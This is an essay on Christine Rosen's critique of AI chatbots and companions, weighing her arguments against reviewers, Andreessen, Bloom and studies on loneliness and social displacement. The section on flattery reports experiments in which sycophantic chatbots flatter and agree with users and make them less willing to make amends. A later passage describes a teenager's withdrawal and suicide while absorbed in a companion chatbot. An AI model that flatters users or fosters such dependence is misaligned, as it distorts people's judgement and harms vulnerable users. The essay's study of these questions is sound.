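# Christine Rosen's critique of AI chatbots, AI companions and machine-mediated relationships

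## Christine Rosen and the argument of "The Extinction of Experience"

Christine Rosen is an American historian and social critic who writes about how technology affects everyday interactions between people. She is a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank in Washington, and a columnist for *Commentary* magazine. In *The Extinction of Experience* (2024), she argues that the more devices and software come between people and the world, the less practice people get at waiting, reading faces and putting up with one another, and the worse they become at these things. She has since applied this argument to artificial intelligence, particularly to programs that offer friendship or care.

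A chatbot is a program that converses with its user in text or speech. Older chatbots picked their replies from scripts. Most current ones run on generative AI, software that produces new text, images or sound after training on very large collections of human work. An AI companion is a chatbot designed for a continuing personal relationship rather than for tasks. One example is Replika, which *Fasten your seatbelt* (Søgaard, Lehmann and colleagues, 2023) dates to 2017.

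### From eugenics to MySpace

Rosen earned her doctorate in history at Emory University, specialising in American intellectual history, according to The Harvard Salient. Her work as a historian led to *Preaching Eugenics* (2004), which GBH's *Christine Rosen* describes as a history of the ethical and religious debates around the American eugenics movement, the campaign to improve the population by controlling who had children. That research may have shaped her later distrust of expert schemes for improving people, though this is an inference from her choice of subjects. She closes her 2024 book by asking for limits on "the more extreme transformative projects proposed by our techno-enthusiasts", and in a Hoover Institution interview that November she complained of a "parenting expertise class" whose shifting advice leaves parents doubting their own instincts.

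Rosen's writing on technology developed around The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and society that she helped found (Mind Matters, *Experience is Going Extinct*, 2024). In *Virtual Friendship and the New Narcissism* (2007), written when MySpace and Facebook were new, she objected to the vocabulary of the sites, where teenagers "managed" their friendships and could promote, demote or delete a friend from a menu. She called this the bureaucratization of friendship. As Mars Hill Audio quotes her, she asked whether sites that promised "a surer sense of who we are and where we belong" made that harder to reach. *Electronic Intimacy* (2012) begins with a letter that a friend from music school sent her in the 1980s after tracking down her address.

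She was also talking to early Facebook employees and researchers in those years. In the Hoover Institution interview, she recalled being struck that they spoke less about making life more fun than about knowing and controlling human behaviour. This is her memory some twenty years later, but it explains why she came to criticise companies as well as manners.

### How an experience goes extinct

The title phrase comes from the naturalist Robert Michael Pyle, who worried about children who never got muddy, ran around in a forest or met a wild animal. He wondered whether they would care, once grown up, if a species died out. They "wouldn't even know what they were missing", Rosen told her interviewer, Peter Robinson. Pyle's idea goes beyond the ordinary complaint that things were better before, because it implies that people who grow up without an experience can't notice its loss. This also makes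 the thesis hard to test. A generation that says it is content with its screens may have lost nothing, or may know too little about what it lost to miss it.

Rosen extends Pyle's idea from nature to nearly everything people used to do in person. She attributes this loss to "mediating technologies", her term for computers, phones, smart speakers, wearable sensors, virtual and augmented reality, and the software, algorithms and platforms that use the data these devices collect. Her own example of life without them is a trip to New York. She ate at a restaurant she had not looked up and had to ask the waiter what a Jerusalem artichoke was. She and a friend bet on which film had made Keanu Reeves famous and left the bet unsettled instead of searching for the answer. Rosen calls these experiences "undatabased", and using a credit card, a review site or a quick search would have changed them.

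Rosen argues that people gave up older ways of doing things voluntarily, because the new ways were easier and gave them more control, and that these conveniences form habits. Someone who can always check in advance comes to dislike guessing, and Rosen finds "a timidity and aversion to risk" behind the power of the tools. Someone who can fill every spare minute comes to feel a wait "as delay" rather than the anticipation it might once have been, in a passage that Nicholas Clairmont quotes in The New Atlantis' *So You’ve Decided To Carry Your Brain Around*. Waiting, boredom and writing by hand all start to seem like problems that a product should solve.

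The products remove friction, meaning the awkwardness, delay, refusal and conflict that come with other people. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta uses "frictionless" as praise, but Rosen argues that awkward conversations and quirky bodies are among the "ill-fitting pieces of experience" that make people human. She also argues that people develop social skill through these experiences, so a person who can avoid an awkward conversation gets no better at having one. In her view, users seldom consider what they give up by avoiding friction, though she does not claim that the trade is always a bad one.

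### Faces, and machines that read them

The argument is most concrete in the chapter on face-to-face contact. Virginia Postrel (2024) considered it the strongest in the book, even though her review for the magazine Reason, *We Still Live in the Physical World*, was hostile. Rosen draws on research from Darwin onward to show how much people convey through expression and posture, often without knowing it. "Facial expression is our primal language", she writes. Looking at another person sets off physical responses, and one scientist she cites believes the human brain evolved primarily for face-to-face communication.

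Rosen also argues that people are losing the skill, but when Robinson asked her about this, she acknowledged, "I can't cite data about this." She relied on accounts from people in diplomacy, business and education, who told her they now have to teach younger staff and students things that earlier generations took for granted. Ben Darr, in Front Porch Republic's *This Machine Kills Experience* (2026), repeats a figure that is consistent with her argument: the time Americans reported spending with friends fell by 37 percent between 2014 and 2019, before the pandemic. But this figure measures practice, and Rosen's argument already assumes that practice has fallen. It does not show how much ability people have lost, or whether they would regain it after a few months in a job.

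In a later chapter, "The Sixth Sense", Rosen moves from people who no longer read each other to machines that do it for them. Her examples include Moodies, an app that analyzes the user's emotions every fifteen to twenty seconds, and SmileScan, which checks the expressions of railway employees in Japan. Insurers pay for research into car sensors that track a driver's mood and alertness, and employers monitor staff through wearable devices. She expects apps that will scan a friend's face and report whether the friend is happy or lying. She asks, in a line quoted by Public Discourse, whether people's own ability to read one another will "weaken as the machines' ability to read us improves".

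Rosen raises two worries, and the evidence for them differs. The first is about who gets to hold information about a person's emotional weak points, a question of power that is worth asking simply because the devices exist. The second is about deskilling, the loss of an ability because a tool has taken over its exercise. The reviewer in Public Discourse credits her with empirical evidence for deskilling, and Front Porch Republic mentions several studies that find an erosion of empathy, many of them linking it to time online. But that link is a finding about phones and social media. Few people have ever used an app that reads their friends' faces, so the studies cannot show what such an app would do to them.

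### What the book says about chatbots

*The Extinction of Experience* says little about AI chatbots and companions. In the introduction, Rosen mentions "posthumous chatbots", which imitate dead relatives using the messages they left behind. She also refers in passing to people who have long relationships with avatars, and to the day when artificial general intelligence might replace everyone. In the first chapter, she describes a 2010 case from South Korea in which a couple let their baby starve to death while they raised a virtual child in an online game, then immediately brings up *Her*, the 2013 film about a man who falls in love with his computer's operating system. Darr's review also mentions robot companions in homes for the elderly. The introduction does not mention Replika, and neither do reviewers who discuss the book's gadgets at length.

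The book's age is probably part of the reason. An old biography at the speakers' bureau All American Speakers lists it as due from W. W. Norton in 2016. It appeared eight years later, less than two years after the release of ChatGPT, and Postrel complains that it relies heavily on sources at least a decade old. The book therefore supplies the premises of Rosen's case against AI companions, but most of the case itself comes from what she has said and written elsewhere.

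The premises also need some adjusting for companion chatbots. A phone call or a social network mediates between people, but a companion chatbot has nobody at the other end, so "mediating technology" is an odd name for it. The most directly relevant part of the book is a philosopher's thought experiment about replacing the world altogether.

### The experience machine and the pill

In *The Experience Machine*, Robert Nozick (1974) asked readers to suppose that scientists could give them any experience they liked by stimulating the brain. They would believe they were writing a great novel or making a friend, but they would actually be floating in a tank with electrodes attached. Nozick asked whether they would plug in for life.

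Nozick expected most people to refuse for three reasons. People want to do things, not just experience doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is not brave, kind or any other sort of person. Finally, the machine would confine them to a world that other people made up, with no contact with any deeper reality. He was arguing against the view that only the felt quality of a life matters to the person living it. If that view were true, refusing would make no sense. When he returned to the machine in 1989, he included "loving someone and being loved in return" among the experiences on offer and allowed that a temporary visit might do a person good.

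Rosen quotes Nozick's confident claim that people want to do things and not just have the illusion of doing them, and adds, "I'm not so sure." She cites a 2018 study by Hindriks and Douven, whose figures appear in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*. In the study, 71 percent of subjects refused a short version of Nozick's machine. When Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill that promised a lifetime of pleasurable experiences with no side effects, acceptance rose from 29 percent to 53 percent.

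In the Hoover interview, Rosen presented this as a change over time, saying that "several generations on" more people would consider living in a virtual reality. The study does not show such a change, because both figures come from the same research in the same year and describe responses to different offers. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the pill changes how a person feels but not what they perceive, so it is more like an amphetamine than a virtual reality. People who take it still meet their real friends, but feel better about it than the situation warrants. In the passage of the book that Public Discourse quotes, Rosen is more careful and reports that most people still turn the machine down.

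Mathis Bitton makes a similar claim in *Raging Against the Experience Machine*, a favourable review in The Dispatch. He writes that Nozick's students overwhelmingly said no to the machine, while students today "often side with the experience machine". The surveys give little support for this. In a study Weijers published in 2014, 84 percent of students given Nozick's 1974 version refused.

Another part of this research offers better evidence for Rosen's worry. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine that they were already in the machine and to say whether they would leave. In one version, only 13 percent chose reality. When Weijers asked what would be best for a stranger who had already spent half her life plugged in, 55 percent chose the machine. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, takes such results to mean that people who refuse to plug in may be showing status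 quo bias, a preference for things as they are, rather than a special attachment to reality. This interpretation weakens Nozick's argument but fits Rosen's rather well. If people tend to stay wherever they find themselves, they could drift into a simulated life or grow up in one without anyone having to persuade them to enter it in one step.

### Old alarms and new ones

Becca Rothfeld (2024) opens her Washington Post review, *Christine Rosen's 'Extinction of Experience' bemoans digital technology*, with a German tract from 1796 that warned of a dangerous new habit, reading, whose victims ignored their friends, neglected their duties and could not stop even at dinner. She remarks that every artifact was once a novelty that some grouch took for the end of civilization, and she finds nothing in Rosen's book to explain why this time is different. Postrel goes further, arguing that most of what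 Rosen dislikes about texting, such as communicating without meeting and escaping from one's surroundings, came in with literacy. She also finds Rosen oddly relaxed about the telephone, which lets a disembodied voice interrupt whoever is in the room, while a video call at least lets people see each other's faces.

Rothfeld goes too far in saying that Rosen has no answer. Rosen raises the objection herself in the introduction, citing the philosopher Theodor Adorno, who in 1954 accused television of a "false realism". She replies that digital media work "on a greater scale and with more power than TV ever could". Broadcasters showed everyone the same advertisements on a fixed schedule, while a social media platform gives each user a different stream and adjusts it in real time to influence what that user does. Adoption was also fast. In 2012 the share of Americans using smartphones rose from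 31 to 44 percent in twelve months, which left little time for manners to adapt. Rosen accepts the charge of moral panic, writing that "we could use a great deal more moral panic" if "moral" means a reminder of what people owe one another.

The reply works for any technology that monitors its user and responds, which books and television sets never did and chatbots do more than news feeds. It does not support Rosen's complaints about typing, text messages and selfies, which fill a good part of the book, because these activities involve no such feedback. The objection is also flawed, because past alarm about reading does not show that reading changed nothing. Postrel herself cites the Reformation and the Thirty Years' War as evidence of what mass literacy did to a shared sense of reality.

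Sympathetic and hostile reviewers largely agree that the book is loosely argued. Rothfeld says that Rosen lists technologies instead of defining technology, and that what follows is "a grab bag of complaints". Rothfeld also doubts that there was ever a shared reality to lose, and asks what serfs shared with their lords. The much friendlier reviewer in Public Discourse notes that Rosen calls strict boundaries between "real" and "virtual" no longer useful, then rests her whole analysis on them. Some of the evidence is weak. Rosen is troubled that 53 percent of young people would rather lose their sense of smell than their favourite device, but Postrel traced the number to a 2011 press release from an advertising agency. Sam Franzini, in The Brooklyn Rail's *Christine Rosen's The Extinction of Experience*, objects to how Rosen treats the case of a tourist killed in Istanbul by a man high on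 paint thinner. Rosen repeats the family's question about whether travel technology had given the woman a false sense of security.

The sympathetic reviewers value the book more as a warning than as a proof. In *The Extinction of Experience*, a review for the Kirk Center, J. Camden Kidwell calls the book "verging on alarmism, yet never Luddite". The Public Discourse reviewer draws out an argument about sameness: everyone who watches a match on television sees it from the same angles, while people in the stadium can look where they like. Other reviewers wanted the book to be angrier. Darr, writing for a localist journal, says that Rosen describes the crime scene but leaves out the suspects. In *The digital rabbit-hole*, a review for the left-wing Morning Star, Andy Hedgecock is disappointed that she avoids the underlying cause. Rosen is ambivalent about that cause. Within a few pages of her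 introduction, she writes both that nobody deliberately set out to create this way of living and that companies engineered many platforms to bring out the worst in people.

Franzini's bluntest remark is that "you can just delete an app", and that this rebuts most of the book. Rosen's answer, in her author's note, is that people who decline a technology still live among those who use it. If everyone else on the terrace is photographing the rainbow, there is nobody to look at it with. Some apps are also unavoidable, as she found on the day of the Hoover interview, when she could not park without one. AI companions are a harder case for her, because nobody needs one for a task like parking, and the people who keep one generally do so because they like it.

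## Her case against AI friends and companions

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, predicted in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World" that every child would have an AI tutor offering "the machine version of infinite love" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). The tutor would be infinitely patient and compassionate, and adults would have a coach, mentor and therapist of the same kind. He also wrote that an empathetic AI friend "really does improve" people's "ability to handle adversity", and that such machines would make the world "warmer and nicer".

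Rosen answered Andreessen that year on Dan Senor's podcast *Call Me Back*. Senor had invited her to respond to an earlier guest, the economist Tyler Cowen, but he read out long passages of Andreessen's essay and asked, half joking, why she was against a warmer and nicer world. The essay "drove me absolutely bonkers", she says in Ark Media's *A techno-skeptic on the A.I. revolution*. Because she was speaking, she gave some steps of her argument only a sentence.

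Rosen accepts much of what Andreessen hopes for. She is optimistic about AI in biomedical research, software that helps radiologists read scans (with a human always involved), and AI collaborators for scientists. But she objects to the idea that chatbots should replace human interactions. In the passages Senor read, Andreessen doesn't quite propose that. He describes a machine at the child's side but doesn't say it should replace the child's friends. He does say that medical chatbots are already more empathetic than their human counterparts, so it is easy to see why Rosen took him to be describing a substitute. Much of their disagreement is about whether people will have AI friends as well as human ones or instead of them.

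### From ELIZA to entitlement

Rosen begins with the human tendency to "impart motives and feelings" to programs that may have none. Her example is ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. It imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning whatever the user typed into a question. Rosen slightly overstates the case when she says people "instantly thought" it had feelings, since some users knew it was a program and confided in it anyway. If anything, that makes her point more worrying, because it suggests that knowing how a chatbot works does little to stop people from getting attached to it. She expected ChatGPT to strengthen the tendency because it mimics people better.

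She then points out that Andreessen describes "a one way relationship", in which everything flows from the machine to the user. Friends normally have to meet each other's needs, but a chatbot has none, so a child who becomes attached to one gets "absolutely zero emotional investment" in return.

Rosen doesn't want a tireless chatbot to replace friends who are "sometimes cranky and impatient with me". When a friend is having a bad day, she asks herself what she can do to help, but if a chatbot disappointed her, she would only ask why it wasn't giving her what she wanted. She says people are "already a pretty entitled species" and doesn't think they need tools that make them more so.

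Rosen's argument about cranky friends would hold even if an AI friend's affection were real, because a friend who never needed anything would still give nobody practice in caring. She also shares the common complaint that AI friends' care is fake.

Rosen doesn't address a tension in her argument. If people readily attribute feelings to programs, they should also be able to worry about those feelings, and a chatbot that seemed tired or hurt might draw their sympathy much as a cranky friend does.

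### The three-year-old on the stairs

Rosen explains how the habit forms with "the tyranny of the three year old", who wants something and wants it now. When her own children acted out, they had to sit on a stair for two timed minutes. She thinks children learn self-control by struggling through those two minutes, and come to wonder why they blew up over a cookie. Smart speakers already let children walk into a room and demand something. She argues that a child who could say "get me this" and always see it appear would become an adult who "expects the world to instantly gratify every need".

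Senor added that his son had relied on an excellent maths tutor but kept arriving late, until she dropped him. Senor told him to phone her and make his case, a lesson he would never have learned from an infinitely accommodating tutor.

The example blurs the difference between patience and obedience. A patient AI tutor can still withhold the answer, and OpenAI has given ChatGPT a "study mode" that asks guiding questions instead. The child on the stair also learned from a parent, and parents can still refuse cookies when there is AI in the home. Rosen's worry is more convincing about companies that sell companionship, because they may lose customers if their products refuse them. Boyd writes in *Offloading Ourselves*, the founding document of AEI's Council on AI Ethics, that the corporation behind a companion has "no interest in offering you resistance, only in being irresistible". Rosen is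 a member of the council but did not write the document.

She again applied her argument about friction to children in unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 633* (2026), calling it "scary" to think of adults who had never practised failing and arguing among people who loved them.

### Replika and its grieving users

After her friend Roman Mazurenko died in 2015, the entrepreneur Eugenia Kuyda built a chatbot from his text messages. Her company, Luka, later made Replika, an app that lets anyone create a companion. Users choose the companion's name, looks and relationship to them. New York Magazine profiled Rosanna Ramos, a 36-year-old who used the app to create Eren, a tall, well-groomed man in his twenties who bakes and reads mysteries. She told the magazine, "I have never been more in love with anyone in my entire life."

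Rosen has in mind a partner made to order, but in February 2023 Replika's companions began to refuse erotic role-play. Italy's data protection authority, citing risks to minors, had ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, and Luka withdrew the feature around the same time. Companions that had been romantic partners for months now changed the subject. Users wrote about grief, and some said the company had lobotomised their partner. In March, Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before the change.

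The episode bears out Rosen's claim that the relationship runs one way. People had become attached to something that had no stake in them and that a company could alter overnight. It also partly supports her worry about demands, since the customers complained and most of them got back what they wanted. It fits less well with her contrast between a friend and a chatbot. A person who says that someone has lobotomised his partner is upset partly on the partner's behalf. That is still sympathy, though misplaced if Replika felt nothing. But these users could not help their partners, because no apology or act of kindness would have changed the software.

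### Relief from loneliness

Rosen's argument implies that AI companions do little to relieve loneliness in the long run, that they take the place of people, and that they make their users worse company. Researchers can test each claim, but a survey that finds heavy users are lonelier doesn't show whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first, since lonely people may seek out chatbots. An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning people to use a chatbot or do something else.

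In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) studied 296 students in their first semester at university. Every day for two weeks, some texted a fellow student they didn't know, some chatted with a supportive bot named Sam, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal. According to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, loneliness fell by about nine percent among those who texted a student and about two percent among those who talked to Sam, which was no better than the journal. Both kinds of conversation involved eight to ten messages a day.

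UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that students had less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journaling. Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did. But students were more likely to respond in kind to a person, and Li concluded that with a chatbot "you never have the chance to give something back", which is very close to Rosen's argument about reciprocity.

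Reciprocity is still only the researchers' explanation for their result. They randomised who the students talked to, and a fellow student differs from Sam in other ways, such as being someone they might run into on campus. Sam also ran on GPT-4o mini, a small and now well outdated model. A better model might do more for loneliness, although Sam's shortcoming was evidently not a lack of warmth. A chatbot that asked for help as well as offering it would test the reciprocity explanation more directly.

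*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, had reached a more favorable conclusion. For a week, participants rated their loneliness before and after a daily session with a chatbot. The average rating fell from 36.64 before a session to 30.74 after it, a small effect by the usual standards (0.20 standard deviations). On most days, participants were also less lonely after a session than people in the control group, and they had underestimated how much the chatbot would help. Loneliness also declined gradually over the week in both groups, so the chatbot was probably not the reason for that decline.

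These results are compatible with those from the student experiment, because De Freitas and colleagues mainly measured how people felt just after a conversation, while Li and colleagues compared loneliness before the study with loneliness on the fifteenth day. Li accepts that people feel better straight afterwards, but told 404 Media that "making people feel momentarily happy is not that hard". Andreessen's claim about handling adversity goes beyond both studies, since neither experiment tested how people coped with trouble.

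Yutong Zhang and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026 that the users who confided most in their AI companions had the lowest well-being, especially if they had few people to talk to, according to SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026). The finding can't establish the claim in the blog's subtitle that companions "deepen the loneliness they soothe", because people choose how much to confide, and those who are already unhappy may have more to confide.

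Most chatbot users notice no effect on their loneliness. In Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026), a survey of 496 Americans, 10 percent said chatbots had made their loneliness better, 5 percent said worse, 45 percent had noticed no change, and 40 percent had never used one. People are poor judges of what would have happened otherwise, but these answers aren't evidence that chatbots have greatly changed many people's lives, for better or worse.

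### Time with other people

Rosen's case depends most on whether chatbots replace time with other people. Someone who talks to a chatbot but still sees as many people gets just as much practice with them as before.

Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) found that 27 percent of American adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social interactions with AI systems. A third of that group, or about 9 percent of adults online, consider the AI a friend.

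*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a four-week randomised trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, with 981 people and more than 300,000 messages. Heavier daily use went with "higher loneliness, dependence, and problematic use, and lower socialization", as quoted by 404 Media. This is consistent with displacement but doesn't prove it, because the researchers randomised features of the chatbot, such as its voice, and largely let participants decide how long they talked. The link between heavy use and seeing less of other people is therefore a correlation, like those in the surveys.

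Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano came closer to a real test in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025). They asked some people to chat with Replika every day and others to play word games. After three weeks, they found no significant overall effect on participants' social health or relationships, though friendships may take longer than that to deteriorate. People who saw the chatbot as more human reported that it had a greater effect on their dealings with friends and family, so the tendency to see machines as human, which Rosen illustrates with ELIZA, may determine who is affected.

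A longer study by the researchers who ran the student experiment followed more than 2,000 people for a year and questioned them every quarter. More chatbot use predicted slightly more emotional isolation later, and vice versa. Dunigan Folk, one of the researchers, told 404 Media that this was consistent with people replacing human relationships. He would not call it a spiral, because other changes in people's lives could explain both the chatbot use and the isolation.

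Gallup's survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 gives Rosen less support than its headline figure suggests. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that a third of them said they had an AI companion, but about 93 percent had at least one strong friendship in person. Even if everyone without such a friendship had an AI companion, nearly four in five of those with a companion would still have a close friend in person. However, those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. They may also see their friends less than they otherwise would, which a single survey can't detect.

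### Flattery and worse behaviour

Rosen's most distinctive prediction, that AI friends will make people more entitled, has the least evidence. She mentions studies of children and smart speakers but doesn't name any.

Myra Cheng and colleagues have come nearest to testing this, in experiments on sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with their users. People who discussed a real quarrel with a sycophantic chatbot came away more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends than people whose chatbot flattered them less. The researchers assigned people to the chatbots at random, so the difference can be attributed to the flattery. Boyd quotes a *Science* editor's summary of a study in which people seeking advice on social situations "preferred and trusted sycophantic AI responses". A company that follows its customers' tastes will therefore be tempted to provide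 such responses.

This is good evidence that a chatbot can make someone behave worse in a dispute, or at least intend to, but it is weaker evidence for Rosen's explanation. She blames the chatbot's lack of needs, while Cheng and colleagues varied how much it agreed with the user. A company could remove the flattery and still sell a companion that needs nothing from its users. If Rosen is right, those users would still get out of practice at reciprocity.

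The experiments also concern advice about particular quarrels, and a person can change their mind after a conversation without changing in character. The students who talked to Sam were less inclined to return its kindness, as Rosen would expect, but the researchers did not report whether they became less kind to their roommates. To test her prediction properly, somebody would have to follow companion users for a long time and ask the people around them how they behave.

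### Bloom, Celeste and the case for AI company

Senor put the objection about past alarms to Rosen, and she again pointed to the speed and scale of the change. He largely agreed with her about children.

The psychologist Paul Bloom has made a more developed case for AI companions, though he was addressing their critics in general, not Rosen. In 2024 he published "In Praise of Empathic A.I." with two other psychologists and a philosopher. He opens a later essay, which appears in RealClearBooks' *A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That's a Problem* (2025), by recalling their argument that in certain ways the latest AIs "might make for better company than many real people do". They thought people should consider what this could offer the lonely before recoiling in horror.

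Some users would agree with him. Boyd retells how a college student used ChatGPT for an assignment on the history of attention and realised within five minutes that nobody had ever "paid such pure attention" to her. Rosen could reply that this reflects poorly on the student's friends, and that people who get used to such attention may come to find their friends unbearable. But her argument depends on the user having friends. Someone who has none may have nobody to talk to except a chatbot, and it is hard to see how going without conversation would teach them sympathy. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on the student experiment, thinks that companions could be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults.

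Bloom's essay, which The New Yorker published in July 2025, partly agrees with Rosen. He calls loneliness "a little like a toothache of the soul", and Pereira (2025), in *In the News*, summarises his worry that filling the void could undermine part of what makes people human. Just as a toothache sends people to the dentist, loneliness can push them to call a friend or ask what they have been doing wrong, and a companion that relieves the pain may also remove that push. Rosen makes much the same argument about friction. Bloom differs mainly in giving more weight to the suffering of people whom that push doesn't help.

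Adults who have chosen an AI partner raise a different objection. In a New York Times conversation that Boyd reprints, a twice-divorced woman of 66 named Celeste defends her relationship with Max, a ChatGPT boyfriend, to her son Ernie. She says she doesn't have to pick up Max's socks, and "If I don't want to deal with him, then I turn him off." Ernie replies, as Rosen might, that disagreement and compromise are part of growing in love. Celeste agrees, which is why she thinks children shouldn't have chatbots, but she says "it's perfect" for lonely people her age.

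Interviews can't show how common her experience is. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) draws on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI companions and finds that the same systems led to good, neutral and bad outcomes depending on the emotional state users brought to them. Such a sample would leave out people who had tried a relationship like this and given it up.

But Celeste is a difficult case for Rosen, even if she is unusual. Pyle's point about people who never had an experience doesn't apply to Celeste, who has been married twice. She knows what she is giving up and has decided she can do without it. Rosen can still think that decision is sad, but she can't attribute it to ignorance.

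The danger to children goes beyond entitlement. Sewell Setzer III, a sociable 14-year-old, withdrew from his family over several months as he became absorbed in a companion on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. He then took his own life. His mother sued, accusing the company of treating emotional attachment as a feature, and the parties settled before trial. Nearly two in three American teenagers and preteens now use chatbots, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), and most say they turn to them for homework and when they are stressed, lonely or anxious. Few of them have had a chance like Celeste's to learn what the alternative is.

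## Chatbot therapy and virtual lives for people who have less

Celeste could compare her chatbot with two marriages, whereas Marc Andreessen's wider defence of life online concerns people whose alternatives were never very good. He gave it in a 2021 interview with the pseudonymous Substack writer Niccolo Soldo, two years before the essay that Rosen attacked on Senor's podcast. The technology critic Nicholas Carr reports in Rough Type's *Meanings of the metaverse* that Soldo had asked Andreessen, "Are we TOO connected these days?"

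### Reality privilege

Andreessen called the question an example of "Reality Privilege". He said that a small percentage of people live among beautiful settings and fascinating people to talk to, work with and date, and that only they ask such questions. For everyone else, he said, the online world "is, or will be, immeasurably richer and more fulfilling" than most of what surrounds them offline. He took the idea from Beau Cronin, a virtual reality developer who was writing about it in 2015, according to The American Conservative. Cronin suggested that people who instinctively defend the physical world may do so because they have "superuser privileges" in it, a computing term for an administrator's unrestricted access to a system.

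Andreessen expected the privileged to call his conclusion dystopian and to demand that society improve reality first. Digital Native's *Reality Privilege and Living Your Life Online* quotes his reply that reality "has had 5,000 years to get good" and still fails most people. He did not want to wait another 5,000 years, and said he and others were already building online worlds that would make life, work and love wonderful for everyone. He also thought fifteen months of Covid lockdowns would have been "profoundly, terribly worse" without the internet.

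Andreessen was surely right about the lockdowns. But the internet helped people through them largely by letting them reach other people, and someone who calls her sister by video has not exchanged reality for a simulation. New Savanna's *Ross Douthat defends real experience* (2021) gives a similar example. Its author, a scholar who was denied tenure in about 1985, writes that without the internet he would be an isolated intellectual, and that it gave him books, readers and colleagues he has never met. His experience supports Andreessen's view of being online, but it is little support for a headset or a chatbot with nobody at the other end.

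The 5,000 years are misleading too, because most of the improvement in ordinary people's health and income came in the last two centuries. Ross Douthat, the columnist whom New Savanna quotes, argued in June 2021 that twentieth-century America "did a pretty good job of democratizing" the experiences people still prefer to have in person. He worried that museums, ballparks and classrooms would become expensive, leaving the masses with a mediocre virtual equivalent.

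### Rosen's objections

Rosen quotes Andreessen's answer in *The Extinction of Experience*. When Peter Robinson read it to her in the Hoover Institution interview, she said it bothered her "to my core". Robinson ended his reading with lines about "supplanting real experience" that are not in Digital Native's version of the answer, so she was responding to something a little harsher than what Andreessen had said.

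Her main objection is that people whose lives are bad have a moral claim on others to make those lives better, which a simulation does not meet. She repeated this to Megan Kenyon of the New Statesman in March 2025, saying that fixing the world is "our obligation to each other as humans" and that handing out "the best VR goggles" instead was unacceptable. Andreessen could answer that nothing stops people from doing both, so her objection also depends on the virtual offer making real improvement less likely. Carr gives a reason to expect this. He argues that if the have-nots spend their days in headsets, the haves get emptier beaches and can "shed all responsibility, and guilt" for everyone else's surroundings. That is a plausible prediction about politics, but nobody has yet shown that it happens.

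Rosen also finds the offer condescending, and says it takes away the moral agency of the people "who you slap the VR headset on". Andreessen had not proposed putting a headset on anyone. He would probably say it is condescending to tell people that the online lives they enjoy are not good enough for them. Earlier in the Hoover interview, Rosen herself conceded that many children are safer playing a video game at home than out on the streets unattended, which is a small example of what Andreessen was describing. Her complaint about choice is stronger when a third party is paying, since somebody who depends on an insurer or a care home has to take what it offers.

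Rosen also doubts that Andreessen would want such a future for his own children, and says, without giving figures, that many people in Silicon Valley keep theirs away from the products they design for everybody else. She was still pressing the point in March 2026, arguing, according to a summary by Mars Hill Audio (2026), that technocrats who embrace reality privilege for themselves cannot be trusted with humanity's interests. This is a fair argument about motives, especially as Andreessen invests in the companies that would sell the headsets. It is a weaker argument about the product, because parents with what Andreessen would call reality privilege, such as the money for camps, tutors and a garden, have less need of a screen than parents without it.

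### Two patients

Rosen's most developed objection is that simulation will divide people into classes, and here she turns from headsets to chatbots. In her example, two people have the same mental health problem. The one with good insurance sees a human therapist every week "and probably get[s] better sooner", while the one with poor insurance "might be offered" a chatbot. She objects to the idea that some people deserve human attention while others "should be satisfied with a simulation of it".

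She was describing a possibility and named no insurer that does this. The example combines a claim that the arrangement is unfair, which a successful trial of a chatbot would not refute, with a claim that the first patient will recover faster, which researchers can test.

Rosen expects "children, the elderly and the sick and the poor" to be the first to get machines in place of human attention. She gave little reason beyond saying that these people's realities are hard, but there is also a plausible economic reason. They all need a great deal of another person's time, somebody else usually pays for it, and they are badly placed to refuse a cheaper substitute. Earlier in the interview she had described television, then video games, as a "very cheap, useful babysitter" for children who no longer had adults in the neighbourhood watching over them.

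The sociologist Allison Pugh found a similar pattern in care work generally. She spent five years following more than 100 teachers, doctors, hairdressers and others, according to the Oman Observer's *Human interaction is now a luxury good* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times column. She concluded that getting another person's care and attention "has become a luxury good", in the column's words as quoted by NYU's Institute for Public Knowledge. The column's examples are concierge doctors and tiny private classes for the wealthy, and hurried appointments and teaching apps for the rest.

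Bill Langlois resembles the people Rosen has in mind, but humans operated the companion he talked to. He was 68, a retired machine operator living in low-income housing for the elderly in Lowell, Massachusetts, when a New York Times reporter met him. His wife was out most of the day, and he talked to Sox, a cartoon cat on a tablet, who discussed baseball and played his favourite songs. He began to cry when he described her arrival in his life (SBS's *Human contact is now a luxury good* reprints the article). Workers in other countries watched, listened and typed Sox's replies, and Langlois knew it. This cheap, distant human attention made him happy.

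Data on who uses chatbots for mental health do not settle whether Rosen is right about the order. Researchers at RAND found in 2025 that about one in eight Americans aged 12 to 21 had used a chatbot for mental health advice, which fits her expectation about the young. Psychiatric Times (2026) lists cost and the difficulty of finding a therapist who takes a patient's insurance among the main reasons chatbots appeal to people, which fits her expectation about the poor. But neither source compares users by income. Psychiatric Times adds that other people find a human therapist intimidating, a problem better insurance would not solve.

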